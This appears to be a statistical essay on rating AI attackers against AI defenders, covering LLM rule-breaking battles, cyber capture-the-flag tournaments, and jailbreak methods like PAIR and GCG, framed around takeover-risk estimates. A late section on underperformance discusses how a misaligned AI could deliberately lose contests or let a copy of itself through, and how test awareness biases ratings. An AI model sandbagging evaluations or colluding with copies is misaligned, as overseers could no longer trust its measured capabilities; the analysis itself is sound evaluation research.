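*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) has a table of results small enough to work through by hand. In each battle, one language model does an office or technical task while another tries to make it break a stated rule, for instance by revealing a secret. An automated check decides whether the rule was broken. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles against all three models, five times in each of 21 scenarios, which makes 105 battles per pairing and 945 in all.

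The table shows the attacker's wins out of 105, with the log-odds in Elo points in brackets.

| Attacker | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 (−311) | 16 (−298) | 22 (−231) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 (−613) | 7 (−458) | 7 (−458) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (−458) | 7 (−458) | 24 (−211) |

The gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 as attackers is the difference in their log-odds against the same defender. Opus leads by 301 points when the defender is Opus, 160 when it is GPT-5.4 and 228 when it is Gemini. Under the model, these are three noisy measurements of a single gap, which the maximum-likelihood fit to the whole table estimates at 223 points.

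The full results of this fit are below. The constant is fixed by giving GPT-5.4's attack a rating of 0.

| System | Attack rating | Defence rating | Handicap implied by the fit | Handicap from the self-pairing | 95% range for the self-pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 223 | 571 | 348 | 311 | 217 to 405 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 536 | 536 | 458 | 328 to 589 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 154 | 419 | 265 | 211 | 133 to 290 |

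The defence ratings are all higher than the attack ratings only because attackers usually lost. The differences within a column are informative. Gemini is 154 points better than GPT-5.4 as an attacker and 116 points worse as a defender. A single strength rating per model can't fit both differences, even with a handicap added, because the gap between two models would have to be the same in both roles. Butler and Whelan describe this simpler statistical model, in which every team has the same home advantage.

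A single role handicap would also require the three self-pairings to have the same win rate. Their win rates imply handicaps of 311, 458 and 211 points. The largest and smallest differ by 247 points, with a standard error of about 79 if all battles are independent. So the role handicap probably varies between models even within this benchmark, and an estimate from one model could be wrong by a couple of hundred points for another.

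One possible reason for GPT-5.4's large handicap is that it refused to attack. Jain and colleagues warn that an attacker model's refusals limit what it can discover. Refusals lower the attack rating without lowering the defence rating, so they inflate the handicap. This matters a great deal for estimates of takeover risk, because a misaligned AI would presumably not refuse its own attack.

The handicap can vary even when the underlying model doesn't. In a separate competition run by Jain and colleagues, teams wrote their own software around one model, gpt-oss-20b, which played both attacker and defender. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 battles, equivalent to an average handicap of 246 points. When both sides used the organisers' baseline software, attackers won 402 of 1,050 battles, a handicap of 83 points. The best and worst defences differed by about 283 points, excluding two teams whose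 defences often crashed. An evaluator who matches two sides on general capability therefore has to match the software around the models too, or count better software as part of a side's capability.

The rules of the contest matter at least as much. Over all nine pairings, Jain and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in 3 of 945 battles after one round, 48 after five, 85 after ten and 108 after fifteen. These rates put the average attacker 999, 509, 402 and 356 points behind the defender. The success rate was still rising when the battles stopped. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut an Opus attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%, a shift of 187 points. Any report of a role handicap therefore has to state the number of attempts and what each side remembers.

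The definition of a win can also change which model looks stronger. Under the main success criterion, Opus is the best defender, with 25 losses in 315 battles compared with 30 for GPT-5.4. Under a broader criterion that counts forbidden text anywhere in the output, Opus loses 48 and GPT-5.4 loses 34.

The designers partly chose the size of the handicap. When they screened candidate scenarios, they aimed for the attacker to win 30% to 70% of battles between equal models, which corresponds to handicaps between 147 and −147 points. The newer models were harder to beat than that. But a benchmark built from scenarios selected for their difficulty can't measure how difficult attacks are in general, and its handicap shouldn't be applied to real networks.

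### Testing whether the ratings add up

The two-role model assumes additivity, which here means that the gap between two attackers is the same whichever defender they face. A table of pairings can test this. Take attackers 1 and 2 and defenders 1 and 2, and write L₁₂ for the log-odds that attacker 1 beats defender 2. If the model holds, then

(L₁₁ − L₁₂) − (L₂₁ − L₂₂) = 0,

because every attack rating and every defence rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Any other value of this double difference is an interaction, an advantage specific to one pairing that separate ratings can't express. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove a general version for tables of agents and tasks. An agent's skill minus a task's difficulty reproduces the whole table exactly when a quantity they call the curl is zero, which for a table like this one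 means that every double difference vanishes.

When the defender changes from GPT-5.4 to Gemini, Gemini's attack improves by 247 points (from −458 to −211), but Opus's attack improves by only 67 (from −298 to −231). The interaction is the difference between these two gains, about 180 points. Based on the other three results, we would expect Gemini's attack to beat its own defence in about 10 of 105 battles, but it won 24.

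The variance of each cell's log-odds is roughly 1/wins + 1/losses. Summing over the four cells gives 0.338, so the interaction has a standard error of 0.58, or 101 points. Its 95% range runs from about −18 to 378 points, which includes both zero and interactions large enough to make predictions for individual pairings badly wrong.

A table of three attackers and three defenders has nine double differences, so judging by the largest alone would exaggerate the evidence against additivity. The largest is 247 points, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini in both roles, with a standard error of 124. A fairer test compares the whole table with the additive fit, which uses five free parameters for nine cells and so leaves four degrees of freedom. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 6.6, and an additive table would produce a value at least this large about 16% of the time, so the test does not reject additivity.

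### Whether to group battles by scenario

The analysis so far treats the battles as independent, but they come in groups of five that share a scenario, and results within a scenario are often alike. For example, Gemini beat GPT-5.4 seven times, with five wins in one scenario, two in another and none in the remaining nineteen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation within each group.

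Whether grouping by scenario widens the standard error depends on the method. The usual clustered formula gives 94 points for the interaction, slightly less than before. Leaving out one scenario at a time and measuring how much the estimate moves gives 156. Most of that comes from one scenario about drafting replies to support tickets, in which Gemini's attack never failed. Without it, the interaction rises from 180 points to 319. When removing one scenario of 21 changes the estimate this much, the approximations behind both standard errors are doubtful. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which both ordinary and clustered error bars tend to be too narrow in small samples, and recommends Bayesian methods that model the groups directly.

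*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that whether to cluster by scenario depends on the question. Clustering is appropriate if the 21 scenarios represent a larger population that the evaluator cares about. If the question is only how these models would do in a rerun of the same 21, the variation that matters is between repeated battles within a scenario. The standard error is then only about 62 points, and the interaction would be hard to attribute to chance. For takeover risk, the larger population is the relevant one, since a real attack is unlikely to match any of the 21 scenarios. Treating the scenarios as a sample also weakens the finding about handicaps, because the 247-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini then has a standard error of 104 to 139 points.

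### Two explanations for the misfit

If the interaction is real, it may be specific to self-pairings. All three models beat themselves more often than the additive fit predicts, 46 times in total against an expected 36. The six pairings between different models show no sign of an interaction, but they allow only one test of additivity. It gives 87 points with a standard error of 168, so a substantial interaction could go undetected.

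It may be easier for a model to manipulate a copy of itself than a different model of equal capability. The table suggests an advantage of roughly 100 points, but this pattern was noticed after the fact and needs testing on new data. Because the method uses self-pairings to fix the constant, a real advantage would make the resulting handicaps too small for contests between different systems. Consistent with this, the direct estimates in the table above are lower than the fitted ones for all three models, by 37 to 78 points.

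The other explanation is that pooling different scenarios creates an interaction where none exists. Suppose one scenario is easy and another is hard. In both, switching to a stronger attacker multiplies the attacker's odds of success by 4, and so does switching to a weaker defender. The weaker attacker's odds against the stronger defender are 1 to 1 in the easy scenario and 1 to 100 in the hard one. The two effects are additive in log-odds within each scenario, but averaging the win rates over both scenarios and then taking log-odds gives a double difference of about −46 points.

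Pooling results across scenarios also hides large differences between defenders. Jain and colleagues repeated three scenarios with 20 battles per pairing. When the defender had to protect a secret from an earlier user's session, Opus lost 30 of 60 battles and Gemini lost 3, which makes Gemini the better defender by 512 points. When the defender had to judge a conference paper by the genuine reviews, Gemini lost 26 of 60 and Opus lost none. Opus's overall 152-point lead over Gemini in defence is an average over such reversals, and a different mix of scenarios could reverse it.

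Fitting separate ratings within each scenario would avoid the problem, but the original table has too few battles. With five per cell, only one of the 21 scenarios meets Ford's condition for a finite fit. In each of the other 20, at least one attacker never won or never lost, or at least one defender never lost.

For these scenarios and rules, the table gives good evidence that attackers were at a disadvantage, that GPT-5.4 was a weaker attacker than Opus, and that Gemini was a weaker defender than the other two. It can't settle whether attack and defence ratings combine additively, and three models are too few to show much about how either rating changes with general capability. A better experiment would include at least four models, because with only three, any choice of two attackers and two defenders includes a model facing itself. Detecting an interaction of 180 points four times out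 of five would take about 260 independent battles per pairing instead of 105. Most of the extra battles should use new scenarios, since repeating the same 21 would not reduce the uncertainty about other scenarios.

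## Results of contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

Three models were too few to show how attack and defence ratings vary between systems. The CyberArena tournament, published in October 2026, included twelve. According to 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, researchers from 2077AI, the University of California and other institutions ran 466 valid matches. Each entrant combined a model with a harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent.

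### CyberArena

Each system in a match runs a vulnerable service and attacks its opponent's. A match has three 20-minute rounds, played in real time. At the start of each round the platform plants new flags, which are secret strings that prove a break-in, and the old flags stop counting. Patches stay in place from round to round, so an attack that worked once may not work again. Defenders can rewrite code and restart the service, but they lose points if automatic checks find that the service no longer works properly.

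A third of a system's score comes from the rounds in which it captures the opponent's flag, a third from the rounds in which it keeps its own, and a third from keeping its service available. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an expected score of 78.6, Claude Opus 5 second with 73.8, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 third with 68.5. The other nine systems scored between 56.3 and 67.1. Newer models, including the two that solved the Zero Energy range, have since overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol.

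These scores show which systems are stronger overall, but not whether attack is easier than defence. Let c₁ be the share of rounds in which the first system captures the second's flag, c₂ the share in which the second captures the first's, and v₁ and v₂ the availability of their services. The first system then scores (c₁ + 1 − c₂ + v₁)/3 and the second scores (c₂ + 1 − c₁ + v₂)/3. Adding the two scores cancels the capture rates, so if both services stay up, the average score is always 66.7 out of 100, whether both systems capture flags in every round or in none.

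Match wins have the same limitation. System i's attack has log-odds aᵢ − dⱼ of beating system j's defence, and j's attack has log-odds aⱼ − dᵢ of beating i's. The advantage of i in the match is the difference:

(aᵢ − dⱼ) − (aⱼ − dᵢ) = (aᵢ + dᵢ) − (aⱼ + dⱼ)

A match in which both systems attack and defend compares the sums of their attack and defence ratings, so any handicap built into one role cancels out. If attacks became 200 points harder for everyone, every defence rating would rise by 200, but one system's advantage over the other would stay the same, and the only change in the results would be more draws.

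This is also why a Bradley–Terry model with one strength per system can fit the matches fairly well. The researchers used one to check their main model, which estimates attack, defence and availability separately and allows for the round, the type of flaw and the difficulty of the challenge. Kendall's τ between the two models' rankings was 0.85, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. With 12 systems and no ties, the rankings agree on 61 of the 66 pairs. They disagree on the top pair, where the Bradley–Terry model reversed the main model's order by putting Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Head to head, Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three, a lead of 44 Elo points if draws count as half. The reversal is not statistically significant (p = 0.41), so CyberArena doesn't settle which of the two is stronger.

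The role handicap has to be estimated from capture rates. In the third round, on the 30 challenges that three models had all solved undefended, GPT-5.6 Sol had a capture rate of 52%, Claude Opus 4.8 37% and GLM-5.3 35%. These rates put GPT-5.6 Sol 14 points ahead of the defences it met, Opus 4.8 92 points behind and GLM-5.3 108 points behind. Opus 4.8 is the most useful of the three here because its overall score, 65.0, is close to the average. Its deficit against a mixed field gives a rough estimate of the role handicap, about 92 points.

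The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Using only challenges that all three models could solve favours the attacker. The researchers also chose pairings for how much information each would add, so Opus 4.8's opponents were not a random sample. The gaps between attackers are somewhat easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 4.8 by 106 points and GLM-5.3 by 121, assuming all three faced equally good defenders. Its true lead is probably a little smaller, because it was one of the best defenders and presumably never had to attack its own defence.

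Some of the fall from 30 solved challenges to capture rates of 35% to 52% would probably have occurred with no defender present. In the undefended test, each model had only two attempts per challenge, which is too few to distinguish a model that always solves a challenge from one that usually does. Choosing the challenges that all three models solved also favours lucky runs.

Attack and defence ability had a correlation of 0.85 across the 12 systems. With so few systems, the 95% range is about 0.54 to 0.96, and part of the correlation may come from harnesses that help in both roles. Still, this is some evidence that one underlying ability drives both ratings, an assumption needed to convert ratings into a capability gap. It does not show that the two ratings rise at the same rate, because a correlation ignores scale. If the strongest system led the weakest by 600 points in attack and only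 200 in defence, the correlation could still be 0.85, and attackers would win more contests between equally capable systems as models improved. Except in cryptography, a system that was especially good at attacking one type of flaw was not reliably good at defending against it.

Much of the difference between the top systems came from how fast they defended. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to its first patch was 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the others. After losing one round, it lost the next 44% of the time, while the others averaged 62%, a difference equivalent to 127 Elo points. In one match, Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaw as GPT-5.6 Sol and two variants of it. GPT-5.6 Sol patched after 1.2 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.8 bundled its repairs together and deployed them after 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost its flag. A CyberArena defence rating therefore partly measures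 speed over a few minutes, which would matter less against an attacker that works over several weeks.

### Why attack and defence success rates cannot be subtracted

The 23 matches in *Cybersecurity AI* involved 46 team deployments, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Attackers gained initial access in 13 of the 46 deployments (28.3%), and defenders patched at least one vulnerability in 25 (54.3%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019). The attackers' odds of success were 0.33 times the defenders', which would convert to a 192-point lead for defence.

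That conversion would be a mistake. In a contest, one side's win is the other side's loss, so the two success rates must add up to 100%. These add up to 82.6%, because gaining access and patching are different events, and both or neither can happen in the same match. The study's list of results gives the full breakdown:

| | Attacker got in | Attacker did not get in |
|---|---|---|
| Defender patched something | 8 | 17 |
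| Defender patched nothing | 5 | 16 |

Attackers got past 32% of the defenders that patched something and 24% of those that patched nothing. Patching presumably didn't help the attackers. The difference could be chance, some patches may have come too late or fixed the wrong flaw, and some machines may have had flaws that were easy for both sides to find.

The apparent lead also changes with the difficulty of the defensive task. Defenders patched and kept the service fully available in 23.9% of deployments, and did both without an intrusion in 15.2%. Compared with the same 28.3% for attackers, these rates would convert to leads of 39 and 137 points for attack, neither statistically significant. The agents' actions were the same in all three comparisons. *Cybersecurity AI* interprets the stricter comparisons as near-parity between attack and defence, but rates for different events can't measure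 parity.

The study can measure the attackers' handicap but not a capability gap, because the same model was on both sides. If access counts as a win, attackers won 13 of 46 contests and were 162 points behind, with a 95% range of 53 to 272. If a win requires capturing a user-level flag, they won 6 and were 330 points behind. If it requires the flag that proves full administrator control, they won 1 and were 661 points behind. Any estimate of the handicap therefore has to state what counts as a win.

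Defence may explain only part of even this handicap. In 16 of the 33 failed attacks, the defender had patched nothing. Attackers had 15 minutes and started with only the target's address, while defenders had administrator access from the beginning. People sometimes stepped in to redirect stuck agents. In a few cases it was unclear whether an attack had failed because of the defence, a missed flaw, a mistake or inaction. *Cybersecurity AI* suggests that language models are by nature better at recognising flaws than at inventing ways to exploit them, but the unequal starting access could also produce this pattern.

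### Fixed opponents and human teams

Many experiments hold one side constant. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), teams of AI agents guard a simulated perimeter against AI intruders. Every intruder runs on the same cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even when the defenders use a stronger one. The intruders' attack rating cancels in any comparison between two defenders, so the results can show how much better one defence is than another, but not how attack improves with capability.

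*No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) uses the reverse design, in which AI attackers face defenders that other researchers trained in advance. Each attacker configuration plays 200 episodes, enough to measure the gap between two attackers that each win about half their episodes with a standard error of about 35 points. But the defenders are programs trained only to protect simulated networks, so they have no level of general capability from which to measure an attacker's lead.

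In April 2026, a team of Anthropic's AI agents competed in the final of the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition alongside ten student teams, each the winner of a regional contest. The AI team finished seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). It had up to 32 agents and little human help, while each student team had eight members. The attackers were experienced security professionals who also used AI agents.

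The AI team finished ahead of four student teams and behind six. Treating these as ten separate contests would put it 70 points below the average finalist, but all ten comparisons rest on a single performance by the AI team. The AI team also faced different attackers from the students. Two of the seven professionals attacked the AI team, and the others attacked the students. The result suggests that AI defenders were within the range of very good students that spring. It compares defenders only with each other, so it can't be used to estimate the gap between an attacker and a defender.

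Earlier entries are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude came 10th of 28 in a regional qualifier in February 2025, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams. It came 6th of 9 in the regional contest in March, where it did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras. During the eight-hour qualifier, Claude eventually stopped doing useful work and wrote mock-philosophical status reports. An hour-long CyberArena match would probably be too short to reveal that kind of failure.

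Competitions without a defender compare people and AI only as attackers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that teams using AI solved challenges faster, but that the best human team solved more.

### Whether ratings hold in another environment

A defence rating is of limited use if it applies only to the network on which the contests took place. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, a project unrelated to CyberArena, tested defenders on one simulated ransomware attack with five malicious stages and varied only the format of the security logs. Two simple rule-based agents detected all five stages in each of three formats. The third format puts a program and its network connection in separate records. With those logs, one agent traced only three stages to the program or machine responsible, while the other, which the researchers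 had designed to join such records, traced all five. Claude Opus 4.8 detected and traced all five stages in the first two formats, but only one in the third.

The evidence needed to trace every stage was present in all three formats. Claude's result comes from a single run, and the attack could not adapt to the defender, so these scores are too limited to convert into rating points. They still matter for the conversion because they show a gap between defenders changing with the environment. One rule-based agent lost two-fifths of its tracing score and the other lost nothing, a difference that ratings from the first environment could not have predicted. An evaluator who counted only detection would have seen no change in either agent. Adjusting the role handicap would not correct for the changed gap, because that adjustment only works if a new environment makes defence equally harder for every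 agent.

Scores can also mislead within a single environment. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network in which AI defenders face a scripted attacker and lose points for disruption. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran KEEP and H-MARL, the field's two reference defenders. They reproduced both published scores, but the 95% ranges were about 20 points wide, while the top two entries on the leaderboard are less than 5 points apart. About 89% of the variation in KEEP's results came from the defender's own random choices, which the standard evaluation does not control. Two runs of identical defenders on the same simulated networks could differ by almost 15 points.

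The simulator also deducts a point whenever a defender orders a machine restored, even if the simulator discards the order because the defender is busy. The challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty. It accounts for 40 points of the 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL, so most of the apparent difference in skill reflects how often each defender gives that order.

Changing the attacker had a much larger effect. Rice and colleagues wrote a second scripted attacker that has the same possible actions but gains full control sooner and concentrates on doing damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. The difference between them grew from 51 points to 273, but the ratio of their losses changed little, from 1.37 to 1.32. In this case, a rating based on ratios would have carried over to the new attacker fairly well, unlike one based on score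 differences. Two defenders and two scripted attackers are too few to establish a rule. The scores also can't be converted into a capability gap estimate until someone decides how large a loss counts as a successful attack.

### Underperformance and refusals

These calculations all assume that each system tries to win. A misaligned AI might have a reason not to, since a low attack rating would make it look safer. Suppose an attacker deliberately loses one in ten of the contests it would have won. Against an equal defender, its win rate falls from 50% to 45%, so it appears 35 points weaker than it is. Against a defender 600 points weaker, its win rate falls from 97% to 87%, which lowers its apparent lead by 266 points. Because its win rate can never exceed 90%, its apparent lead over any defender can never exceed 382 points, however strong it is.

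A win rate that levels off at 90% against ever weaker defenders doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry curve, so it would be a warning sign. But a capable system could underperform without producing this pattern. If it lost to each opponent as often as a model rated 300 points lower would, its record would fit that lower rating, and win rates alone couldn't reveal the underperformance.

If systems hold back when attacking, the measured handicap and the estimated required margin are both too large, so defenders would believe they were safer than they are. If systems hold back when defending, the estimated margin is too small, and defenders would be more cautious than necessary. It would be more dangerous if a system defended well in tests but let a copy of itself through in a real attack.

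Awareness of being tested can bias a rating even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. A model that recognises that a network is artificial may take risks it would avoid if detection had consequences, which would raise its measured attack rating. It may instead follow its rules more strictly than usual and attack less effectively. Evaluators can check for this bias by running the same attacker against the same defender in settings that differ only in how artificial they look. If the win rate changes, awareness is a likely cause, but an unchanged rate might only mean that the model recognised both settings as tests.

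Refusals are easier to count than deliberate losses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, while a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol came first in CyberArena, so either the tournament's tasks did not trigger its refusals or the researchers had special access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two access tiers for approved defenders, so a model's name alone does not identify what an evaluator tested.

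Excluding refusals from the count can change which setup scores higher. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86 of 203 tasks (42.4%) with one harness and 81 of 181 (44.8%) with another. The second figure leaves out 22 tasks on which safety policies blocked all three attempts. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the second rate to 39.9%, below the first. That is the right way to measure the product as people can use it. For a misaligned AI that would not refuse, neither 44.8% nor 39.9% is quite right, because the blocked tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

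### Conditions to state beside a rating

Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, and none gave all the details needed to compare its numbers with another table's. For contests between AI systems, the essential details are the exact model version and access tier, the harness and tools, what each side knew at the start, the time limit, the budget, the number of attempts, any human help, and what counts as a win.

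The harness can matter as much as the model. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that matching a model with a suitable harness changed results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. If that factor raised a win rate from 20% to 52%, the gain would be 255 points, about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GLM-5.3 as an attacker in CyberArena. The effect was smaller in *CyberPersistBench*, where GLM-5.2 completed 64 tasks with one harness and 66 with another.

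Time limits alone can determine the result. An attack as slow as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run through Zero Energy would count as a loss in a 20-minute CyberArena round.

A tournament that gave every side the same amount of money could rank AI systems differently from one that gave every side a single agent. A CyberArena match cost an average of $30.60 for Claude Opus 5, $17.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $4.70 for GLM-5.3, so an attacker could run six copies of GLM-5.3 for the price of one Opus 5. If each copy had a 35% chance of success and the copies succeeded independently, at least one of the six would succeed 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because copies of a model tend to miss the same flaws and a defender that notices one attack can prepare for the others.

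## When one rating per player gives wrong predictions

Ratings are useful because they predict contests that nobody has run. Twelve systems make 66 possible pairings, and 12 ratings give a forecast for every one. The forecasts can fail in two ways. In some games there is a clear order of strength, but the gap between players A and C doesn't equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In others there is no order, because the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

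### A clear order whose gaps don't add up

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. These results are transitive, but the rating differences they imply are not additive. The first two win rates imply differences of 35 and 14 points, so A should lead C by 49 points and win 57% of their contests, but a 90% win rate implies a lead of 382 points.

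If all three pairs play equally often, the maximum-likelihood fit predicts win rates of 67% for A against B, 64% for B against C and 78% for A against C, and each prediction is off by 12 percentage points.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that an Elo fit can even put players in the wrong order. Suppose that player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Over 100 games per pairing, player 1 wins 110 games and player 2 wins 140. An Elo fit matches each player's expected total wins to the actual total, so it rates player 2 77 points above player 1, although player 1 is favored against both of the others. In the same way, an AI attacker that narrowly beats every defender could rank below one that nearly always beats weak defenders but usually loses to strong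 ones. Against a strong defender, the lower-rated attacker is more dangerous.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, prove that ratings preserve the order of the players if the evaluator first compresses the results, so that a narrow advantage counts almost as much as a large one. Player 1 then comes first because it beats two opponents and player 2 beats only one. This works well for ranking players but is less useful for estimating a capability gap, which depends on the size of the differences that the compression distorts.

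Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player a second number, which they call consistency. The log-odds that i beats j become

vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where s is strength and v is consistency. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. This model fits the example from Lanctot and colleagues exactly if A and C have a consistency of 1 and B has about 0.13. B's strength is then 273 points below A's and 109 above C's, but its results are so erratic that it plays both of them nearly even. An AI defender could behave like this if its success depended mostly on whether it happened to notice the first sign of an attack.

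### Cycles, and when ratings are exact

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every player has the same number of wins, so all three get the same rating and every prediction is 50%, no matter how much data is collected.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that one rating per player can reproduce every win rate if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A sum to zero. If ratings reproduce the win rates, each log-odds is the difference between two ratings, so the sum is (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A), which is always zero. Conversely, if every such sum is zero, we can construct the ratings by giving one player a rating of zero and every other player a rating equal to their log-odds of beating that player. These ratings also give the right log-odds for every other pairing.

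The sum is 1,145 points in the 90% cycle and −333 in the example from Lanctot and colleagues (35 + 14 − 382). The two failures therefore have the same mathematical source, but differ in whether the part that ratings can't express is large enough to change who wins.

Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to separate the cyclic part from the rest. A player's rating is the average of its log-odds against everyone in the table, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part is whatever the rating differences don't explain. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, the ratings in Elo points are 57 for A, −31 for B and −26 for C.

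| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds in points | Rating difference | Cyclic part | Win rate from ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 241 | 88 | 153 | 62% |
| B over C | 70% | 147 | −6 | 153 | 49% |
| C over A | 60% | 70 | −82 | 153 | 38% |

With three players, the cyclic part is the same in each pairing and equals a third of the sum around the loop. Here it is larger than any rating difference, and the ratings alone predict the right favourite in only one of the three pairings.

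Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, adds the cyclic part back. In its simplest version each player has a rating and two further numbers, x and y, and the predicted log-odds that i beats j are

rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

A player's x and y are like coordinates on a map. The extra term favours i when j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i around the centre, so players spaced evenly around a circle each have an advantage over the next one anticlockwise. In the worked case, placing A, B and C evenly around a circle with a radius of about 13.3 units gives each the required 153 points over the next.

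A model with ratings and a cyclic part can fit any three-player table perfectly, so the perfect fit here is no evidence that the model is right. A table of 12 players has 66 win rates. The ratings account for 11 free numbers and the cyclic part for the other 55, so the model is simpler than the table only if a few extra numbers capture most of the cyclic part.

In a small test, Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ordinary ratings and a multidimensional version to results among eight Go programs (seven versions of AlphaGo, plus Zen). The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between actual and fitted win rates, was 0.85 for ordinary ratings and 0.35 for the multidimensional version. Three of the programs formed a cycle: AlphaGo version A beat version B 70% of the time, B beat Zen every time, and Zen beat A 60% of the time. Ordinary ratings picked the wrong favourite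 in two of these pairings, and the multidimensional version in none. However, both models were judged on the results they were fitted to, which favours the model with more free parameters.

Bertrand and colleagues ran a fairer test on a wide range of games played by computers. They hid a fifth of the pairings and predicted them from the rest. On average, their two-number rating predicted the hidden results better than both ordinary Elo and multidimensional Elo with more numbers per player. The gains were largest in games that experts considered cyclic, such as a simplified form of poker. In tables of pure noise, the extra numbers made predictions worse.

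They also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Chess showed a single order of strength once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less orderly, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The restriction to frequent opponents matters because small samples create cycles by chance. If three players are exactly equal and each pair plays an odd number of games, then a quarter of the time each player will win one pairing and lose the other, which forms a cycle.

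### Who plays whom, and near-copies

When the log-odds of winning are not additive, a player's rating depends on the schedule as well as on how well it plays. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that at least two schedules then lead to different final ratings, however many games the players complete.

In the worked case, if the only pairings are A against B and B against C, A is rated 388 points above C. If A and B each play only C, A is rated 70 points below C. The two estimates differ by 458 points, which is the sum of the pairwise rating gaps around the loop.

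Hamilton and colleagues also prove that any fixed schedule that links all the players has exactly one set of final ratings. Ratings can therefore stabilize, and a second tournament with the same schedule can reproduce them, even when a different schedule would reverse the players' order. This makes stable ratings poor evidence that a game has a single scale of strength.

Adding near-copies of a player effectively changes the schedule, because everyone then plays that kind of opponent more often. Lanctot and colleagues report that in their example, the predicted chance that A beats C falls from 78% with one copy of B to 63% with ten, against a true rate of 90%. The error is larger in a cycle. With ten copies of B in the 90% cycle and equal numbers of games per pairing, the fit gives A a 95% chance of beating C, although C beats A 90% of the time.

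Copies of a player would not distort the ratings if results were additive. They could easily do so in a table of AI attackers and defenders, because developers release several versions of one model and evaluators run the same model with different harnesses. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which weights players by an equilibrium strategy for choosing among them, so that adding exact copies does not change the ratings. Lanctot and colleagues object that this method can ignore most of the data and is very sensitive to which agents are in the pool. They prefer voting rules, some of which also resist copies, but voting produces a ranking or a set of winners, not the size of a gap. To estimate a gap, it seems simplest to give each family of near-copies the total weight of one player and report how much this changes the ratings.

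### Attackers against defenders

Attackers meet only defenders, so a table with two roles has no three-player cycles. The shortest loop runs through two attackers and two defenders, and its sum is the double difference described earlier, so interactions take the place of cycles. A table of 12 attackers and 12 defenders has 144 win rates. The ratings account for 23 free parameters, and interactions account for up to 121 more.

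*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a table of success rates for two automated attack methods, PAIR and GCG, against an original language model and two versions trained to resist attack. The rates show a clear interaction between attack method and target model.

| Defender | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | GCG's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 61.6% | 117 |
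| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 23.4% | −115 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 7.2% | 25.3% | 256 |

GCG is the stronger attack on two of the defenders and the weaker attack on the third. All the percentages are consistent with 320 trials per pairing. If that is the number, the 232-point shift between the first two rows has a standard error of about 41 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The choice of attack also changes the comparison between defences. AdvGame-DPO-MD leads Self-RedTeam by 353 points against PAIR but trails it by 18 against GCG. AdvGame-DPO-MD's developers focused on attacks written in readable language, such as PAIR's.

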